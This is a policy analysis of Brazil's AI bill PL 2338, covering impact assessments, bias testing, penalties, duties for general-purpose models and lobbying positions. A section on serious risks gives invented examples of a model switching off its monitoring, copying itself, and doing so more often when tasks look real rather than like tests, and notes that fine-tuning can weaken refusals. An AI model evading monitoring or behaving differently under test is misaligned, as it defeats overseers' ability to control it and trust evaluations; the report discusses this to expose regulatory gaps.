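| Safety | Developer | Carry out tests to check that the level of safety is appropriate | Test |
| Reliability and safety | Deployer | Document tests of both | Document that presupposes a test |
| Accuracy and robustness | Both | Use tools or processes that make it possible to evaluate them; for developers, these must record how the system operates | Log or other record |
| Discriminatory results | Deployer | Use tools or processes to find unlawful or abusive results | Check, with no set method |
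| Discriminatory bias | Both | Prevent and reduce it where the system's application creates the risk | Measure |
| History of the system | Both | Deployers document the relevant stages of its life; developers keep a record of how they governed its development | Document |
| Understanding results | Both | Provide information that lets people interpret the results, subject to trade secrets | Measure |
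| Human oversight | Both, with the deployer documenting it | Enable the people in charge to understand the system and intervene | Measure and document |

The only explicit testing requirement concerns *segurança*, Portuguese for both "safety" and "security". So a developer might reasonably test whether its system could injure someone, whether hackers could break into it, or both.

Companies only have to make it possible to evaluate a system's accuracy (how often it is right) and robustness (how well it copes with unusual or hostile inputs). A company that kept careful logs but never analysed them might technically comply with that clause. It would have more trouble with the impact assessment, because it could hardly say how effective its measures were without looking at the results.

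The duties on bias are uneven too. Deployers have to look for discriminatory results, while developers only have to take measures against bias. This makes some sense, because discrimination often shows up only once real people use a system. But a developer can test the system on sample data before selling it, and can usually fix a fault once for all its customers.

Human oversight must cover normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The people responsible must be able to understand and interpret what the system does, make decisions and step in. A company can forgo oversight if it proves that oversight is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then use effective alternatives. A bank that screens millions of transactions a day could perhaps use this exception for individual decisions and have people check samples instead.

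### Extra duties for public bodies

Public bodies that use high-risk AI have to record who used the system, in what case and for what purpose. They must make it easy for citizens to get an explanation and a human review of decisions that significantly affect them. They also have to publish their preliminary assessments, but these assessments are optional, so a body that never did one would have nothing to publish.

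A public body must stop using a system if an impact assessment, including the one required before biometric identification, reveals risks that the body can neither eliminate nor substantially reduce. This is the clearest case in which an assessment's result has a legal consequence, though the draft gives no threshold for a substantial reduction.

The same rules would apply to private companies that run public services, such as a water company with a municipal contract. The ANPD would set a reasonable period for public bodies to bring the systems they already use into compliance.

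### What the Senate removed from the 2023 version

The version Pacheco introduced in 2023 contained much more detail on how to test and assess a system than Gomes's draft, which keeps general references to tests of safety and reliability. Campos Thomaz's *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), a law firm's memo, lists robustness tests among the 2023 version's requirements for high-risk systems. The bill itself, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), also named accuracy, precision and coverage, and tied the tests to the sector and type of application.

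The 2023 bill also required automatic logs, while the draft allows any suitable "tools or processes". The bill's duties on bias included checking the data for human prejudice and having an inclusive team design the system. The draft calls for measures against bias but doesn't specify any.

The impact assessment lost more of its original requirements. Palhares and Villela (2023) summarised the original bill for their law firm's clients in *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial é apresentado no Senado Federal*. The bill itself fixed part of the method by requiring four stages: preparation, identifying the risks, reducing them, and monitoring. Assessors needed technical, scientific and legal knowledge and had to be functionally independent, so they could work at the company but could not simply take orders from the product team. The authority could also decide when someone from outside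 the company had to carry out or audit the assessment.

The company had to record, among other things:

- the known and foreseeable risks, how likely and serious they were, and how many people they might affect;
- how the system worked;
- the process and results of its tests, especially for discrimination;
- the measures it had taken, and the risk that remained after them.

Updates to the assessment had to include some consultation with interested parties. The published conclusions had to cover at least the system's purpose and context, the measures to reduce risk, and the remaining risk. Public bodies had to hold a public consultation and hearing before using a high-risk system.

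Gomes said he had partly accepted ten amendments from six senators to remove excessive requirements from the impact assessment. Some of the old list probably was excessive for a small company. But requiring the test results was not an extra burden for a company doing an honest assessment, since it needs them anyway to know whether its measures work.

The draft is stricter than the 2023 bill about when a company must carry out an impact assessment. The 2023 bill required one if the company's preliminary assessment had found the system to be high risk, so a wrong classification could delay it. The draft instead bases the requirement on how the system is actually used.

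Regulators could restore much of the old detail through their own rules. But companies would point out that the Senate deliberately removed it, and a regulator might not want to begin its work on AI with that dispute.

### The overlap with data protection law

Under the LGPD, the ANPD can already require a data protection impact report from a controller, the company or public body that decides why and how to process personal data. The report must describe at least the types of data, the methods for collecting and securing them, and the controller's analysis of its safeguards.

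Under article 27 of Gomes's draft, a company required to produce both documents can prepare them together. Zanatta and Rielli see this as a way to save work, and it would be for the CV tool, since both documents would describe the applicants' data and who could see it.

The algorithmic impact assessment and the data protection impact report under Brazil's data protection law (LGPD) can't replace each other. A company could collect CVs lawfully and store them securely while its hiring tool ranked women unfairly low. The control software for a water network might process no personal data and still need an algorithmic impact assessment because it could hurt people. PL 2338 would also make the assessment's conclusions public, while the LGPD does not generally require private companies to publish their reports.

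Different companies may also write the two documents. In recruitment, the supermarket would usually be the controller, so it would write the data protection report. The software company would do much of the algorithmic assessment. It would also be a controller if it trained the tool on CVs for its own purposes.

### Penalties

Under Article 50, regulators could warn or fine a company, publicise the offence, bar the company from regulatory sandboxes for up to five years, or forbid it to process certain databases. They could also suspend the system temporarily or permanently, which would harm many companies more than a fine.

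The limit on fines is unclear. The draft allows up to R$50 million per offence "or" up to 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil, after taxes. Under the 2% limit, a retail group with R$10 billion in revenue could be fined up to R$200 million, four times the fixed amount. The LGPD also uses 2% and R$50 million, but it caps the percentage-based fine at R$50 million. If the Senate meant to copy that rule, the "or" is a mistake, and large companies have good reason to ask the Chamber to fix it.

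Regulators setting a penalty must consider factors such as the harm, the offender's good faith and finances, and its regular use of internal procedures to reduce risk, including impact assessments. A good assessment could therefore reduce a fine for a different violation. Senator Mecias de Jesus wanted to stop regulators from combining penalties for the same conduct, but Gomes refused. The draft does, however, require regulators to take earlier penalties for the same act into account. Public bodies face the same penalties except fines.

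The assessment could also matter in court, because Article 37 requires judges to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or if the way the system works makes the victim's case excessively hard to prove. A company that had kept no test results would then have little evidence for its defense.

### An example: testing the CV-ranking tool

Suppose the software company wants to know whether its CV-ranking tool treats women and men equally. All the figures here are invented.

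It first runs the tool on 40 old applications for cashier jobs, 24 from women and 16 from men, and shortlists the top ten, who are five women and five men. The selection rate is 5/24, or 20.8%, for women and 5/16, or 31.3%, for men. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67, so women are shortlisted about two-thirds as often as men.

That looks bad, but the sample is tiny. If one woman had taken one man's place on the shortlist, both rates would have been exactly 25%. A common way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true ratio in about 95 out of 100 repeated samples. The approximate formula is:

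ratio × e^(±1.96 × s), where s = √((1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of women and men on the shortlist. For the 40 applications, the range is 0.23 to 1.94, so the tool could be fair or strongly biased against either women or men.

The company therefore repeats the test with 400 applications and a shortlist of 100. The ratio is now 0.62 and the range is 0.44 to 0.86, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The engineers find that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and more of the women have gaps because they took time off to look after children. They remove this factor and run the corrected tool on the same 400 applications, then on 400 new ones.

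| Test | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 40 applications | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 5 of 16 (31.3%) | 0.67 | 0.23–1.94 |
| 400 applications | 48 of 240 (20.0%) | 52 of 160 (32.5%) | 0.62 | 0.44–0.86 |
| Same 400, corrected tool | 56 of 240 (23.3%) | 44 of 160 (27.5%) | 0.85 | 0.60–1.19 |
| 400 new applications, corrected tool | 57 of 240 (23.8%) | 43 of 160 (26.9%) | 0.88 | 0.63–1.24 |

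The company needs to retest the tool on both the original applications and new ones. Only the tool has changed in the first retest, so the eight extra women on the shortlist are there because of the correction. The second retest lets the company check that the correction doesn't work only for the original applicants.

The result is better, but it doesn't prove that the tool is fair, because the last range still includes ratios well below 1. PL 2338 doesn't set a minimum acceptable ratio. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The corrected tool's estimated ratio would be above 0.8, but not by enough to rule out a true ratio below it.

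A careful company would write down:

- **the risk:** the original tool shortlisted women at 0.62 times the rate of men, which affects their right to equal treatment;
- **the benefit:** the tool applies the same criteria to every applicant;
- **the measure:** the company removed gaps in employment from the ranking;
- **its effectiveness:** the ratio rose to 0.85 on the same applications and was 0.88 on new ones, with the ranges beside both figures;
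- **what remains:** a smaller gap may persist, so the supermarket will track the results for real applicants and the company will test again after any significant change.

A careless company could write that it had identified a risk of gender bias, removed a factor from the ranking and found the measure effective. Until regulators set more detailed rules, it would be hard to show that such an assessment failed to meet the requirements of article 25.

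The supermarket would need to do its own testing, because the ratio could be quite different if its recruiter read only the top 40 CVs instead of the top 100. It would also need to think about race, which is harder to test because many applicants don't state theirs on a CV. The LGPD treats racial origin as sensitive data and restricts its use, so the supermarket would need a legal basis for collecting it and would have to keep the answers from the people choosing whom to hire.

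## What the bill asks of general-purpose and generative models

A company that sells a CV-ranking tool knows what its customers will use it for, but a company that sells a chatbot doesn't. The same chatbot might write a birthday poem, fix a programmer's code and rank CVs, and only ranking CVs is on PL 2338's list of high-risk uses. If that list were the bill's only rule, the chatbot's maker could argue that it had almost no duties. Most of the duties would fall on the business using the chatbot to rank CVs, such as a supermarket, which has no way to examine the model.

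The 2023 version addressed this problem only by requiring providers of general-purpose systems to include the intended purposes in their preliminary assessment, according to the English text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*, 2023). That requirement is little help when people buy a product for its very wide range of uses. The Senate later added a separate section of duties for these models. The article numbers below follow Gomes's draft of 3 December 2024. The committee deleted one of these articles two days later, so some numbers may differ in the Senate text.

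### Three definitions

Article 4 defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a model that is trained on large datasets and can perform many different tasks, including tasks its makers did not specifically train it for. It defines generative AI as a model specifically intended to create or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. Most chatbots fit both definitions, while a program that only composes songs is generative but not general-purpose.

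The duties apply to systems that are "general-purpose and generative". Read strictly, this would leave out the song program, but Gomes almost certainly meant "or", since he accepted an amendment from Senator Alessandro Vieira to cover generative systems as well. Zanatta and Rielli read the definition of systemic risk the same way.

The bill defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects of these systems "with significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". Batista's slides for the Chamber's special committee, *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (2025), and Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) quote this wording as the current text.

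The bill's definition of systemic risk is very broad. It has no minimum number of victims, no list of dangerous capabilities and, unlike the EU's law, no threshold of computing power. A model that gives worse medical advice to poor people could meet it as easily as one that helps somebody build a weapon. Leaving out a computing threshold has an advantage, since one based on today's computers would soon be out of date. But the broad definition also means that two developers could disagree about whether similar models pose a systemic risk.

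### Who decides that a model poses systemic risk

Article 29 requires developers of general-purpose and generative systems to carry out a preliminary assessment themselves, identifying the expected levels of risk, including any systemic risk. This assessment is compulsory for them, although the one in article 12 is optional for everyone else. The maker of a song generator would therefore have to do an assessment that the maker of a cancer-detection tool could skip, though the latter would still have to meet the duties for high-risk systems.

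The assessment has to consider the uses the developer can reasonably expect and the bill's criteria for high risk. For those criteria, the draft refers to "Section I of this Chapter", but that section contains only a general duty to keep systems safe, and the high-risk rules are in the previous chapter. Regulators could work out what the Senate meant, but the criteria would still be a poor fit because they mostly concern what people use a system for, and a general-purpose model can be dangerous because of what it is able to do.

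A developer that finds no systemic risk avoids most of the duties in this part of the bill, so it has a reason to find none. The ANPD could probably overrule the developer through its power under article 12 to reclassify systems. However, that article doesn't mention systemic risk, and a developer might challenge the decision in court. The 2023 version provided for penalties if a preliminary assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untruthful, but article 12 of the draft does not.

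### What developers must do before release

The table shows the main duties. Those in article 30 apply before a developer makes a model available for commercial purposes.

| Subject | Which systems | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Systemic risk | Describe the model |
| Tests | Systemic risk | Document the tests and analyses carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, "as appropriate and technically feasible" |
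| Remaining risks | Systemic risk | Document the risks that the developer could not mitigate |
| Training data | Systemic risk | Use only lawfully collected data and publish a summary of the datasets |
| Energy | Systemic risk | Follow applicable standards to reduce the use of energy and resources |
| Instructions | Systemic risk | Write technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand |
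| Cooperation | General-purpose and generative systems that other companies build on | Help those companies reduce risks and respect people's rights while the service runs |
| Synthetic content | Any system that generates it | Include an identifier showing where the content came from or whether it is authentic |

The testing duty is weaker than it looks because Article 30 requires developers to "document" testing without expressly requiring them to carry it out. A developer that had run no tests could say it had nothing to document. A regulator would reply that nobody can manage foreseeable risks without looking for them. That seems the better reading, but the Chamber could settle the matter by adding "carry out". Developers have to publish only a summary of their training data. Article 30 doesn't require them to publish their test results or send them to anyone.

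Four amendments would have limited these duties to systems on the high-risk list. Gomes rejected them because the text already confined the duties to systems with systemic risk. Article 33 lets the ANPD simplify or waive any duty in this part of the bill, depending on the risk and the state of the technology. Developers can write codes of good practice and use them to show that they comply with article 30.

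The duty to inform other companies matters most when a business rents access to a model through an API, a connection between two pieces of software, because the business can see the model's answers but not how the developer trained it. Article 32 requires the developer to cooperate with the business throughout the service. In the draft of 3 December, Gomes limited this duty to the extent of each developer's participation, which gives a developer some room to argue that a problem arose in the customer's product.

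Article 19 requires an identifier on synthetic content at every level of risk. The identifier could be a visible label or a hidden signal that software can detect. Films and other artistic works can carry the notice in their credits or metadata if there is no risk of spreading false information. Data Privacy Brasil argues that the bill still lacks compulsory labelling of AI-modified content, presumably because a hidden signal doesn't help someone who sees a fake video in a chat group. The article also doesn't specify whether the developer or the deployer must add the identifier. The requirement covers text too, although a signal hidden in the choice of words may disappear when someone rewrites a paragraph.

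### The duty to reduce risks, which the Senate deleted

Article 31 of the draft contained the only direct duty to mitigate risks from generative AI. Before commercial release, developers would have had to adopt measures to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, freedom of expression and access to information. They would also have had to give regulators proof of those measures on request. The duty covered every generative system, whether or not it posed a systemic risk.

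Gomes kept the article on 3 December and dropped it on 5 December, as part of the deal with the opposition that got the bill through committee. Senator Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, told reporters he was worried about freedom of expression, according to Brasil de Fato. The full Senate did not restore the article, according to Senado Federal's record.

The worry about speech had some basis, because a duty to mitigate risks to "the integrity of information" could lead a company to suppress lawful opinions. But the deletion also removed the duty to mitigate risks to other fundamental rights, including the right to life. The Senate could have cut the words about information and kept the rest.

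Developers still face some pressure to reduce risks. The general duty of safety in article 17 applies, and a developer that must list the risks it could not mitigate will probably try to mitigate the others. But a regulator that wanted to punish a developer for weak safeguards would now have to rely on a general clause.

### How well the duties fit the most serious risks

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, test for dangers that Brazilian senators hardly discussed. The tests cover whether models can help with biological and cyber attacks, whether humans could lose control of them, and whether they behave differently when they are being tested. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model.

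To learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer can compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Suppose 20 volunteers with only the internet plan a laboratory procedure that uses a harmless substitute for a dangerous virus, and they get 30% of the critical steps right on average. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) Another 20 use the model with its safeguards switched off and average 54%, and 20 more use the version that customers would get and average 33%. Without safeguards, the model nearly doubles the average score, but the safeguards remove 21 of the 24 extra percentage points.

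PL 2338 covers this risk only by interpretation. A deliberate epidemic would affect the rights to life and health, so the danger fits the definition of systemic risk. But article 29 requires developers to consider reasonably expected uses, and a developer could say that it doesn't expect its customers to make weapons. If the developer did accept that the model posed a systemic risk, it would have to document the trial and the remaining three points. Article 30 sets no limit on the risk that remains, so under that article the developer could release the model even if the last group had scored 54%.

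The relevant bans in article 13 depend on a system's purpose, so they probably wouldn't cover a general chatbot that gave out a recipe for making drugs from household cleaning products. Zanatta and Rielli think the bans do cover an app designed to show young people how to make such drugs.

Cyber attacks are somewhat easier to fit into the bill. The draft lists harm to cybersecurity among the criteria for adding high-risk uses, and article 42 requires companies to report serious security incidents, including those that interrupt critical infrastructure. A developer would therefore find it hard to call a cyber attack unforeseeable. Testers typically give a model a practice network with known weaknesses and measure how far it can break in, but the draft doesn't require this or any other particular test. The reporting duty begins only after regulators have set a deadline and defined which incidents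 count as serious.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot easily stop it. Testers look for early signs by giving a model a long task in a simulated workplace and checking whether it switches off monitoring or copies itself elsewhere. The bill doesn't mention this danger. Its rule on human oversight covers only high-risk uses, though a regulator could argue that loss of control is a foreseeable risk to fundamental rights. That argument would work only for models on sale, because article 30 does not apply until commercial release. Before then, a developer may use a new model inside its own laboratory for months and give the model access to the laboratory's computers and code.

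The bill does not address models that behave differently when they are being tested. Suppose a model switches off its monitoring in 1 of 200 simulated tasks. The researchers suspect it can detect that the tasks are artificial, so they rewrite them to look like ordinary office work. The model then switches off its monitoring in 9 of 200. A developer that ran only the original test would document a rate of 0.5% instead of 4.5% and still comply with article 30. This gap weakens the bill's other duties too, because documented tests are useful only if they reliably predict the model's behavior in use.

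Regulators could fill some of these gaps with codes of practice or detailed rules. Gomes also added a clause under which the SIA would periodically study whether the law needs updating, but only Congress could make any changes.

### A foreign developer with no office in Brazil

Most of the models in question come from abroad. The draft defines a developer by what it does, wherever it is based, and article 1 sets rules for AI systems "in Brazil", so a foreign company that sold chatbot subscriptions to Brazilians would very probably have to comply. The LGPD is clearer, because it expressly covers companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in Brazil. The bill's rules on general-purpose models have no such clause and don't require a foreign developer to appoint a local representative.

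Enforcement would be harder than establishing that the law applies. A regulator could fine the company but might find no Brazilian bank account to collect from. It could also order the company to suspend the system and, if the company ignored the order, ask a court to block access. In August 2024, for example, Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block X, which had closed its Brazilian office and had no legal representative in the country. X appointed one, paid its fines and returned in October.

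Regulators could also turn to companies within their jurisdiction. Articles 16 and 18 require distributors to check that a system complies with the bill's governance measures before it goes on the market, so a Brazilian firm that resold a foreign model might have to ask for the model's documentation. But both articles are in the parts of the bill about high-risk systems, so a reseller could argue that they don't apply to a general-purpose chatbot. These options would have little effect on a model that people can download from a foreign website.

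### A Brazilian company that adapts an open model

Suppose a company in Recife downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy. The company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on Brazilian court decisions and sells it to law firms as a research assistant.

The company would probably count as a developer because it sells the system under its own name. Article 18's rule on companies that substantially modify a system also supports this reading, though the draft doesn't define a substantial modification. The company would have to do the preliminary assessment in article 29 if its assistant was still general-purpose or generative, and the assistant's answers would need an identifier. If it also sold the assistant to judges to help them apply the law, the use could be high risk, in which case the company would also have to do an algorithmic impact assessment.

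It is hard to say whether the Recife company would inherit the duties for systemic risk. Article 30 applies to models under free and open-source licences, so the original developer would still have to comply after giving the model away, at least if the release has a commercial purpose. But if the Recife company also had to comply in full, it would need to summarise training data it had never seen. Making each company responsible for its own changes would be sensible. Article 18 has a rule like that for high-risk systems, but the section on general-purpose models doesn't, so the ANPD would have to do this through its power to simplify duties.

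The company should test the model again in any case, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests even when the new data is harmless, such as court decisions. The original developer has no way of knowing that this has happened.

Article 1 also requires the SIA to create simpler rules for open and free standards and formats that are not high risk. Senator Mecias de Jesus wanted to exempt these standards and formats from the law entirely. Gomes refused because he considered the research exemption already broad.

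### The February 2026 bills on high-impact systems

Two bills that reached the Chamber on 24 and 25 February 2026 would add to these rules. *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026), a client note from the law firm Demarest, summarises both.

The stricter bill, PL 762/2026, would require an impact assessment for "high-impact or critical" AI systems, and companies would have to register and obtain certification before operating in Brazil. The ANPD would issue the certificates and set the technical requirements. Providers would also have to keep logs for audits and investigations, publish transparency reports on high-risk uses, and pay consumers for damage caused by system failures, even if nobody had been careless.

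Certification before launch would be a large change, because under PL 2338 a developer decides for itself whether its model poses a systemic risk and no outsider has to check its tests. Registration would also give regulators a name and address for a foreign developer. But certification would delay launches. If the ANPD took six months to certify a model, Brazilians might wait that long for a product available elsewhere, or use it through a foreign connection. A certificate would be only as reliable as the tests behind it, and whether general-purpose models would need one depends on how regulators applied the bill's classification rules.

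PL 704/2026 deals less with testing. It would direct AI policy towards fighting corruption and reducing inequality, ban systems that reinforce inequalities, and require social impact assessments. Demarest lists public procurement, credit scoring and the monitoring of financial flows among the bill's priority uses. A developer could meet these requirements without checking whether its model can help with a biological or cyber attack.

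## The main positions on the bill

Nearly everyone who lobbies on PL 2338 accepts that riskier uses of AI should carry heavier duties. They disagree about which uses are risky enough to warrant those duties, how much a company should have to do before launching a product, and who should check its work.

Digital rights groups and trade unions want binding duties to protect the people AI systems affect. Industry federations and technology associations want fewer duties, most of them written by each industry's own regulators. The federal government and the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, want a flexible law alongside investment in Brazilian AI. These positions overlap. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) also wants incentives for AI developed in Brazil, and Data Privacy Brasil, a rights group, wants the law to include technological sovereignty among its principles.

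### Binding duties to protect people's rights

When a program rejects a job applicant, she usually hears only that the company chose someone else. She doesn't know how the program scored her or whether it marked down other women too, so she has no reason to complain. Even if she suspected discrimination, the employer and its supplier would hold the evidence. A law that relies on complaints will therefore miss much of this harm, which is the best argument for making companies look for it in advance.

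Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), on the original version of the bill, argued that AI can reproduce society's existing discrimination. The coalition wanted developers to take responsibility for transparency and diversity from the design stage onwards.

The Coalizão's later briefing for deputies cites COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. Of those who faced no new charges, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The program's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true, because the two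 groups had different overall rates of new charges.

ProPublica could run this test only because Florida's public records law gave it access to the scores. A Brazilian journalist would have no similar way to get the scores from a private company's hiring tool.

André Fernandes, a coalition member, gave Brasil de Fato another example involving COMPAS. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge used Eric Loomis's score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check how his score was calculated. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 but ruled that a score could not be the deciding factor.

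Rights groups also argue that softer rules have not protected people. Fernandes complained that the Senate had turned many of the bill's rules into "good practices" and considered the remaining controls only partly sufficient. Data Privacy Brasil points to X, LinkedIn and Meta, which started training AI on people's personal data by default after changing their terms of use. The LGPD already gives people a right to object, but the organisation argues that companies have made it almost impossible to exercise. It wants PL 2338 to include an explicit right to object to AI training.

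This example is better evidence about enforcement than about voluntary rules, since the LGPD is binding. In July 2024 the ANPD ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It let Meta resume at the end of August, after the company agreed to make it easier for users to object. A new right would probably need similar enforcement to work.

Data Privacy Brasil also wants the bill to define "vulnerable groups", a term it uses but does not define, and to stop sectoral regulators from setting their own procedures for impact assessments. A single procedure would make assessments easier to compare across industries, though it might not suit either hospitals or banks very well.

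Trade unions have a further reason to support binding duties, because an employee usually can't refuse to work with the employer's software. The Centrais Sindicais, Brazil's union confederations, backed the bill in a joint note that describes AI spreading through every kind of work. SEESP, the São Paulo engineers' union, raised the issues of human review of decisions about pay, hours and safety and the lack of union seats in the SIA, the proposed system of AI regulators, in its *Nota Legislativa Relacionada ao PL 2338/2023*.

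The rights groups are less convincing on costs. The Coalizão claims that a compulsory preliminary assessment would not affect innovation because research and development is exempt. But companies consider the cost of launching a product when deciding whether to develop it, so the assessment would have some effect on innovation, though it may well be small.

### Fewer duties, with sectoral regulators in charge

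In *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema*, Pontes (2025) presented CNI's case to the Chamber. He argued that the bill covers too much, defines high risk too vaguely, and places a disproportionate burden on start-ups and small companies. He also warned that the new rights for users would lead to lawsuits. He predicted that costs would rise, investment would fall, and Brazil would only consume other countries' AI.

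The argument about small companies is mostly that the same compliance cost takes a larger share of their revenue. If an impact assessment cost R$100,000, an invented figure, it would take 5% of annual revenue at a company that brings in R$2 million, but 0.01% at one that brings in R$1 billion. The large company probably also has lawyers and engineers who can do the work, while the small one has to hire them.

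The bill makes some allowance for small companies. CGI.br notes that article 67 requires separate criteria for small companies and start-ups that help develop Brazil's technology industry, and that article 73 provides for simplified rules for some research and public-interest projects. But small companies can't know how much these articles will help until regulators write the details. The rules should also be relaxed only so far, because a company with three employees can sell a diagnostic tool to a hospital with thousands of patients.

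CNI's other main complaint is that the bill covers harmless uses. Pontes's examples of industrial AI included a system that detects drowsy drivers, a driverless vehicle that moves goods around a factory, and a robot that weeds fields. CNI wants the law to apply only to high-risk and prohibited uses. This would change very little for the weeding robot, because weeding isn't on the high-risk list and the bill would impose few requirements on it anyway.

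CNI has a better case with the drowsiness detector. Article 14 classifies evaluating workers' behaviour as high risk, so a mining company that put the detector in its trucks might have to meet all the duties for high-risk systems, even though the device is meant to prevent crashes. The item on education excludes monitoring purely for safety. The Chamber could add the same exclusion to the item on work, as long as it didn't cover employers who used the recordings to discipline drivers.

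Many in industry would also prefer sectoral regulators to decide what counts as risky. ABES (2023), the Brazilian software companies' association, argued, for example, that AI in aviation is best supervised by ANAC, the civil aviation regulator, which issued 4,098 resolutions and ordinances between 2006 and 2023. ABES wanted central principles and guidelines, but no risk categories fixed in advance.

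The argument for sectoral regulation is persuasive for aircraft, where a mistake by a regulator who doesn't understand them could kill people. It is much less persuasive for recruitment, which has no regulator of its own, so some general authority would still have to cover such gaps. CNI accepts a central authority, but only as a coordinator, and wants sectoral rules to prevail over general ones. The Coalizão replies that article 16 already puts sectoral regulators in charge of the technical details in their own markets.

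A guide from the Minas Gerais industry federation, FIEMG, raises a more fundamental objection. Its chapter on liability argues that Brazil may not need special rules on compensation for harm caused by AI. The Civil Code already makes people pay for damage from inherently risky activities even if they were not careless, and consumer law does the same for defective products. The chapter also criticises "high risk" and "excessive risk" as European terms that don't fit Brazilian liability law. It suggests that Congress could have considered compulsory insurance, which would help victims get paid and make companies' costs more predictable. Another chapter says regulation is necessary, so the guide's contributors don't all reject the bill.

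Much of the disagreement between industry and rights groups comes from having different kinds of harm in mind. Existing liability law probably works well when a factory robot breaks someone's arm, because the victim knows what happened and can sue, but it works badly when a job applicant never learns that a program rejected her.

In 2021, the Chamber passed PL 21/2020, which was close to industry's position. Deputies who still prefer that approach could use CNI's proposals to move the Senate text back towards it.

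### A flexible law and investment in Brazilian AI

The federal government treats regulation as one part of a larger AI policy, because even an excellent law could leave Brazil dependent on foreign companies for almost all its AI. Its Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan projects R$23 billion of investment from 2024 to 2028, including money for computing and training. Hungria, in a dissertation at the University of Brasília, interprets PL 2338, the plan and an earlier national strategy as parts of a single model for governing AI.

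Investment could also help with oversight. A country with its own developers and computing centres has more people who know how to test a model, so it doesn't have to rely as heavily on foreign companies' documentation.

Ribeiro often presents AI as an economic opportunity. In August 2026 he argued that Brazil must not miss its chance in the new digital economy, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). He also supports Redata, a package of tax incentives for data centres. President Lula created it through a provisional measure, which took effect immediately but lapsed because Congress didn't approve it in time. The Chamber then passed a replacement bill. In June, Sobreira reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026) that Ribeiro was urging the Senate to vote on it quickly.

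Ribeiro does not want to put the incentives in PL 2338, because the Chamber has already approved them separately. Keeping them separate lets them pass without waiting for the AI bill, but technology companies could then get their tax breaks without accepting any new duties, which gives them less reason to want PL 2338 to pass.

Ribeiro wants the AI law itself to be a "living law", a phrase he used at a conference in Portugal, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The history of PL 2338 shows why a legislator might want one. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week before the commission of jurists finished the draft that became the bill, so the Senate had to add the section on general-purpose models later. If Congress needs years to make each change, regulators need some power to update the rules themselves.

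But flexibility can make a law stricter or weaker. The Coalizão also calls the bill a living law because regulators can add new high-risk uses under article 15. Other articles let regulators simplify or waive duties. Companies would have strong reason to oppose a new high-risk use and little reason to oppose a waiver, so a regulator under pressure might find it easier to remove duties than to add them. Ribeiro would have to say which kind of flexibility he wants before either side could decide whether to support it.

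Ribeiro and the government agree on investment. The government proposed a supervisory structure in its complementary bill of December 2025, but Ribeiro has yet to publish his text, so the public doesn't know how much of that structure he accepts or which duties he would loosen. Ribeiro, who belongs to the centre-right Progressistas party, needs a majority in the Chamber. The government first has to get its own ministries to agree, which it apparently struggled to do in 2024.

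### What each side won and lost in 2024

In the last week of November 2024, senators and ministries renegotiated Gomes's draft. Two researchers who favour strict rules, Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, described the talks in an opinion piece for Brasil de Fato. By their account, technology companies wanted fewer obligations, and CNI also wanted to remove protections for workers. Social media platforms and allies of the former president Jair Bolsonaro focused on the rules about online content.

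Valente and Martins also reported that the federal government had quietly supported the draft, but began to back wider exemptions and a fixed list of high-risk uses once its economic and industry ministries joined the talks. Ten days earlier, on 18 November, Lula had told the G20 that the world needed governance that would mitigate AI's risks as well as maximise its opportunities. Valente and Martins don't name their sources and clearly disliked the change, so their account is weaker evidence than a government document would be. It is plausible, though, since industry ministries often hear different complaints from those that deal with rights.

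Gomes read out the new draft on 28 November. It made more projects eligible for simplified rules, including those that serve the public interest or help Brazil become technologically independent. The attempt to stop regulators from adding to the list of high-risk uses failed.

Workers lost the most in the new draft, which removed most of article 58, including measures to reduce the risk of mass dismissals and to ensure human review of automated decisions about workers. Valente and Martins don't directly attribute these cuts to CNI, but they report that CNI was pressing for them. Zanatta and Rielli say that Gomes removed workers' right to take part in impact assessments at CNI's request. Together, the two accounts make it very likely that CNI was responsible for much of what workers lost.

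According to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça*, the remaining provisions would require regulators and the labour ministry to write guidelines on reducing harm to workers, particularly job losses, and to encourage training. An amendment to article 58 would have restored human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary measures. Its justification mentioned a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women.

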